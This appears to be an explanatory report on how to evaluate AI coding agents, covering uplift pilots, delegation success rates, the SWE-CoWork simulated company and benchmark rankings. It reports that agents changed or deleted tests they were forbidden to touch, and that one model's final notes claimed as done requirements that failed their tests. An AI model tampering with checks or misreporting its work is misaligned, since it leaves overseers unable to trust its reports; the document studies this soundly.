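METR did this in a small pilot, reported in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Every participant had eight hours to make the same model-training script run faster, and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Nobody had to work without AI, which avoids the main problem of the second trial. The model that did better on benchmarks was also more useful here, but this is one comparison on one task, and a task with a measurable result is already close to a benchmark.

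### Research tasks that agents finish alone

Companies can also record how often agents complete the work their staff give them, as OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) does for the company's researchers. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed, without human help, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%.

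These tasks were real work that researchers wanted done. But OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise doesn't measure the agents' improvement alone. Such a change could have a large effect, because success depends heavily on the type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. A team that delegated equal numbers of both would see a 52% success rate. If it switched to four monitoring tasks for every serving task, the rate would rise to 68% with the same agents.

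The 54-point gap between these two kinds of work is much larger than the gaps between leading models on most benchmarks. No single score can predict both rates, so a benchmark is more useful to a particular team if it reports results by type of task. To check how well those results predict real work, researchers would need several models' actual success rates on the same type of task.

Some work has no test that could go into a benchmark. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's estimates of the length of tasks AI models can complete, and added tasks that depend on judgement. In one of the added tasks, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Progress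 on automatically checkable tasks remained exponential. A rising score on coding tests is therefore weak evidence that an agent can decide what is worth building.

### A simulated software company

Most of the newer benchmarks change one or two things about SWE-bench, such as the size of the tasks or the number of messages. *SWE-CoWork* (Lei, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) changes many at once. The agent joins a simulated software company with 26 colleagues, each with particular responsibilities and limited knowledge. The benchmark has 101 assignments in 101 real repositories, covering 11 programming languages.

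KIberblick's *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (2026) describes assignments in which an agent gets a handoff note of about 200 words and access to a project board, documents, chat histories and old code changes. The requirements are scattered among six colleagues on average, and some sources contradict each other. Within eight hours, the agent has to collect the requirements, resolve the conflicts, write and test the code, and leave a note on what it has finished. The average reference solution adds almost 3,000 lines of code in 60 files. An assignment counts as complete only if every test passes.

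| Model | Fail-to-pass tests passed | Assignments completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.9% | 8 of 101 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.8% | 7 of 101 |
| Seed Evolving | 39.1% | 1 of 101 |

The other eight models completed at most one assignment each. DeepSeek V4 Pro sent its colleagues almost no messages and learned only about 2% of the requirements they knew.

The two columns are consistent because one missing piece is enough to fail an assignment. If GPT-6 Astra's 62.9% is an average over assignments, it still passed about 60% of the tests, on average, in the 93 assignments it failed. Five or six independent parts per assignment would be enough to produce this gap. If the agent gets each part right 62.9% of the time, it completes an assignment of m parts with probability 0.629^m, which falls to 7.9% when m is about 5.5.

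But this calculation does not fit a second result. Lei and colleagues also gave GPT-6 Astra the complete requirements at the start, which raised its share of passed tests to almost 79%. With 5.5 independent parts, it should then have completed 0.79^5.5 of the assignments, or about 27%, but it again completed 8 of 101. The extra information must have helped mostly in assignments where the model's work had other faults too. With so few completions, a gain of several percentage points could have gone unnoticed, but hardly one of 19 points.

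The records of Claude Opus 5.5 show where requirements got lost. It sent 93% of its first questions about an item to the colleague responsible, but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. In 153 of the 450 cases where a colleague asked it to wait, it never followed up. Of the failed tests that could be matched to a requirement, 56% were for requirements it knew about but hadn't implemented correctly. Its final notes listed 826 requirements as done, but 255 of them, almost a third, failed their tests. A manager who relied on the notes would not have known about these silent misses.

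On other recent benchmarks, agents also often complete part of a task but rarely all of it. *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on Stripe Evals, which tests payment integrations, the average score was 78.1% but only 29.4% of runs passed every check. On *ClawMark*, which simulates office work over several days, the highest weighted score was 75.8, but the highest rate of full success was 20.0%.

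Realistic workplace simulations don't always produce very low completion rates, though. *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) simulates a nine-hour workday with 15 colleagues, in which the agent must complete every required duty and take no prohibited action. Claude Fable 5.2 solved 69.6% of the 56 workdays, although 13 of the 18 models stayed below 20%. The work isn't programming, so these percentages aren't directly comparable with SWE-CoWork's. Still, low scores on a combined benchmark in late 2026 may soon rise.

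### Reasons to test more broadly

The best argument for broader evaluation is that success rates change a lot with the setting. Scores fell sharply in SWE-Interact, where a demanding user replaced the single message, and in BOBA-Bench, where requests came in chains. In SWE-Journey, scores depended heavily on who the simulated user was. Someone deciding how closely to supervise an agent needs a success rate for their own situation, and a score from fully specified single tasks can be far from that rate.

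Broader tests can also measure how much time and how many tokens a model uses. In SWE-Together, Claude Opus 4.8 scored five percentage points higher than GPT-5.5, a lead that could be chance. Wu and colleagues also report that Opus 4.8 took 23.3 minutes and produced 74,000 tokens per task, compared with 10.7 minutes and 29,900 tokens for GPT-5.5. The time depends partly on the servers that run each model, but for many developers this difference will matter more than the difference in scores.

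Finally, some faults can appear only in a broader test. SWE-bench gives an agent no colleagues to follow up with and doesn't check whether its closing summary is true. In SWE-CoWork, 94 assignments explicitly prohibited changes to the existing tests, but agents changed or deleted test code in 15 of them. Forgotten questions and false reports waste the time of people working with an agent, even when most of its code is good.

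### Reasons to be sceptical

Realistic benchmarks are expensive to run because agents take so long to complete the tasks. One attempt at every SWE-CoWork assignment can take up to 808 hours of agent time, or nearly 8,900 hours for eleven models. Even in SWE-Together, whose tasks are much shorter, Opus 4.8 needed about 85 hours for two attempts at each of the 109 tasks. Evaluators can finish sooner by running many attempts in parallel, but they still have to pay for the same amount of compute.

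The high cost leads to small samples, which make the results less certain. *SWE-DIVE* (2026) gives agents simulated users with different personalities and finds that changing requirements lead to more regressions, but this preliminary result comes from only 11 tasks. With so few tasks, a 50% score has a margin of error of about 25 percentage points. SWE-CoWork has more tasks, but the models complete too few of them to rank most of the models. GPT-6 Astra completed 8 of 101 tasks, with an interval of 4% to 15%, and nine of the eleven models completed one or none.

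Each simulated person in a benchmark may also behave unrealistically. GPT-5.6 Terra plays the colleagues in SWE-CoWork, and the builders control how they cooperate. An agent that never follows up loses more points if colleagues often ask it to wait, and nobody has measured whether real colleagues ask this as often as the simulated ones. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, classified the agents' behaviour for the analysis of lost requirements. The main scores don't depend on that classification because the tests are ordinary programs.

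Broader evaluation would also be a waste for someone who only wants to pick the best agent, if the same agents always ranked highest on both simple and broader tests. A simple benchmark would then identify the best agent at a fraction of the cost, even if its percentages were unrealistic.

### Whether the order of models changes

SWE-Interact allows the cleanest check because its agents did the same tasks with and without a demanding user. Its five models' scores in the two conditions had a correlation of 0.91, so a model's score from a single message was a good guide to its score in conversation, even though most scores fell sharply. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from fifth place to third, which reversed the order of two of the ten pairs of models. With 75 tasks, chance could explain both reversals.

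Comparisons across benchmarks are rougher because the harnesses and settings differ. The table shows pairs of models that appear in more than one benchmark, with the scores in the same order as the names.

| Models | One test | Another test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 | SWE-bench Verified: 96.0%, 95.0% | BOBA-Bench chains: 61.6%, 51.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5 | Terminal-Bench 4.0: 57.9%, 44.5% | BOBA-Bench chains: 53.2%, 51.5% |
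| GPT-6 Astra, GLM-5.3 | BOBA-Bench chains: 53.2%, 51.2% | SWE-CoWork tests: 62.9%, at most 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra | BOBA-Bench chains: 66.7%, 53.2% | SWE-CoWork assignments: 6.9%, 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | SWE-Together: 63%, 58% | SWE-Interact, demanding user: 26.7%, 24.7% |

No model that clearly leads another in one column clearly trails it in the other. The only reversal, between Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, is due to a single assignment. The size of the gaps is much less consistent than the order. Opus 5 and Fable 5 are practically tied on SWE-bench Verified but ten points apart on chains of requests. GPT-6 Astra and GLM-5.3 are practically tied on those chains, where each request comes with a full specification, but far apart in a company where the agent has to find out what to build.

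A few comparisons aren't enough to show how well rankings agree in general, and a large enough change in the setting can reorder the models. In SWE-Touch, for example, MiniMax M2.7 fell five places when users made conflicting edits. A high correlation can also hide disagreement about the top few models, which are usually the ones a buyer is choosing among. If a study includes both very weak and very strong models, almost any two benchmarks will put them in a similar order.

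The objection therefore holds when the goal is to separate strong agents from weak ones, which a cheap benchmark can do. It fails when the candidates are closely matched, particularly on an old benchmark where they all score above 90%, or when someone needs to know how often an agent will succeed. An evaluator with a limited budget could use a large, cheap test to drop the weak candidates and spend the remaining money on realistic tests of the others.

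### One combined benchmark or several separate ones

A combined benchmark like SWE-CoWork can reveal faults that arise between the stages of a job, such as when an agent learns a requirement but doesn't implement it. But a failed assignment doesn't by itself show whether the agent asked the wrong person, misunderstood the answer or wrote faulty code. *VibeSWEBench*, by Islam, Ali and colleagues, also combines several kinds of work, including building new projects, extending them and repairing bugs, with feedback along the way.

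With separate benchmarks, users can pick the ones that match their question and ignore the rest. For example, *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) examined when splitting work among several agents helps. The study needed tasks that involve building a whole program, take hours, and have enough hidden tests to track the score every few minutes. Only benchmarks that ask for a complete program or library, such as ProgramBench, Commit0 and NL2Repo, met all three conditions. The study then dropped Commit0 because agents working on it can run the tests that determine the score, so they never have to judge for themselves whether they are finished.

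But an agent may ask good questions when that is its only task, yet fail to ask them in the middle of a 3,000-line change. Separate scores for each skill can therefore mislead readers about how well the agent does the whole job.

Running a combined benchmark in several versions, each with one difficulty removed, avoids much of this trade-off. One such version, SWE-CoWork's run with complete requirements, showed that missing information lowered the share of tests GPT-6 Astra passed by about 16 percentage points but was not the main reason it left assignments unfinished. A version that adds a ready-made plan, or one that divides the assignment into smaller requests, could narrow down the cause further. Each version costs as much as another full run, so it makes sense to remove the difficulties that a particular group of users would not face.

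### Testing on an organisation's own code

An organisation that tests agents on its own repositories does not have to ask whether a public benchmark resembles its work. Its private code is also much less likely to be in the models' training data, and its engineers can decide what counts as finished.

*When Coding Agents Outpace Review* (2026) introduces PACE-Bench, a broader evaluation with 43 production tasks from established company repositories. For each task, the agent gets the existing code and a product requirements document, which describes what the company wants built. An automatic evaluator then checks the agent's patch against a list of "Code Points", conditions that the finished change must meet, instead of giving a single verdict. Experts audited all 750 Code Points, about 17 per task, and the evaluator's verdicts agreed with those of independent experts 95.2% of the time. The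 best of 11 combinations of model and harness fully delivered six of the 43 requests (14.0%).

That effort may be too much for a small company, and the result is still uncertain with only 43 tasks: six successes give an interval of about 7% to 27%. The result also applies only to the code, tasks and standards of the organisations involved, so another company can't use it to judge its own agents. Public benchmarks remain the only way to compare results from many developers on the same tasks.

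A cheaper option is to keep records of the tasks that staff already delegate, as OpenAI does, including the type of work, the expected time by hand, and whether the agent produced an accepted result without help. To compare two agents, the organisation can assign one of them to each task at random, as METR did with people in its pilot, so that a change in the mix of tasks doesn't distort the results. If one agent really succeeds half the time and the other 65% of the time, about 170 tasks for each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A large team might delegate that many in a few weeks. A small team would have to accept a less precise answer, or use public benchmarks to choose an agent and its own records to decide how much checking the work needs.
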